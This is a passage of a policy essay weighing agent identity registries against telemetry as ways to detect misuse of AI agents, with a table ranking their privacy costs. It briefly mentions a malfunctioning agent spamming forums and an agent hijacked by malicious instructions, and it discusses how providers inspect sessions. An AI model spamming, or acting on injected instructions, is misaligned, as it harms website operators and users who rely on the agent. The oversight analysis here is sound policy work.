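If misuse is found through complaints about an agent's ID, somebody has to be harmed first. An agent that spends a week planning a cyberattack may visit only ordinary websites, which can't learn from its ID what the user asked for, so nobody complains until the attack. With pathogens, the first sign might be an outbreak. Finding such plans early requires examining what people ask their agents to do, and the provider is usually best placed to do that. A user who only gets advice from a chatbot may never send an ID to anyone.

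Websites can sometimes notice trouble themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums, whose operators use the agent's ID to alert its provider. The operators still have to examine the posts, which is also a form of inspection. It is much narrower than reading the whole session, because they see only what the agent sends them.

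Some proposed uses of IDs need much more inspection. Before sending confidential files to another person's agent, a user might want proof that nobody had hijacked it. In the paper's example, a trusted outsider checks the agent's entire interaction history for malicious instructions and adds a certificate to its ID. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem and suggest testing the agent's behaviour instead. They also note that a user could hide the connection between two agents by copying text from one to the other. A provider could detect this by comparing what the user typed to each agent, but they consider this suitable only where the stakes are high.

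A certificate issued without checking would be more private but not very useful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't.

An identity system needs little inspection if it only traces people after a complaint, but a lot if it is meant to catch them before they do harm. In the second case, the inspector's label can be traced to a person. Telemetry avoids this if it discards the labels, but then it can't be used to stop the attacker.

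### Which regime costs less privacy

| Baseline and design | Lower privacy cost |
|---|---|
| Provider classifies everything anyway and deletes the labels after counting; websites demand one lasting identifier | Telemetry |
| Sealed hardware classifies text and releases only a noisy total; websites demand one lasting identifier | Telemetry, except for people who object to any machine reading |
| Provider would classify a customer's text only because of the reporting duty; agents need IDs only for large payments | Identity |
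| People run agents on their own computers; agents need IDs only for large payments | Identity |
| Provider classifies everything anyway; agents need IDs only where users already give their names | Close, and it depends mainly on who keeps the labels |

These rankings cover only privacy. Telemetry can show a government whether malware requests are rising, which a registry can't, but it doesn't identify anyone a fraud victim could sue. He and colleagues argue that when an agent causes legal harm, the victim has a remedy only if the agent can be reliably traced to a definite person. That is a good argument for requiring identity where agents sign contracts or move money, but a poor one for making Maria's agent identify itself to read about herpes.

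Providers could publish the share of their interactions that no misuse classifier currently scans without exposing anyone. A reporting duty would expand inspection only slightly if that share is 0.1%, but greatly if many businesses have negotiated exemptions and the share is 30%.

The most useful fact to know about per-agent identity is how often websites would demand an ID. Researchers could send test agents to a thousand health, news and shopping websites every few months and record how many refused to show an ordinary page without one. Much of the worry about tracking would fade if only banks and telephone companies asked for an ID, but the case for identity would be much weaker if health websites started asking too.

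Researchers could also take a hundred solved scams involving agents and check how many the police could have solved with account records and internet addresses alone. If the answer were 95, requiring IDs would sacrifice a lot of anonymity to solve the other five. They should also record how many identifiers led to the real culprit. He and colleagues expect a black market in which criminals pay other people to register agents for them, as has happened with other real-name systems. If most traces ended with people who had sold their names, honest users would have given up their anonymity for very little benefit.
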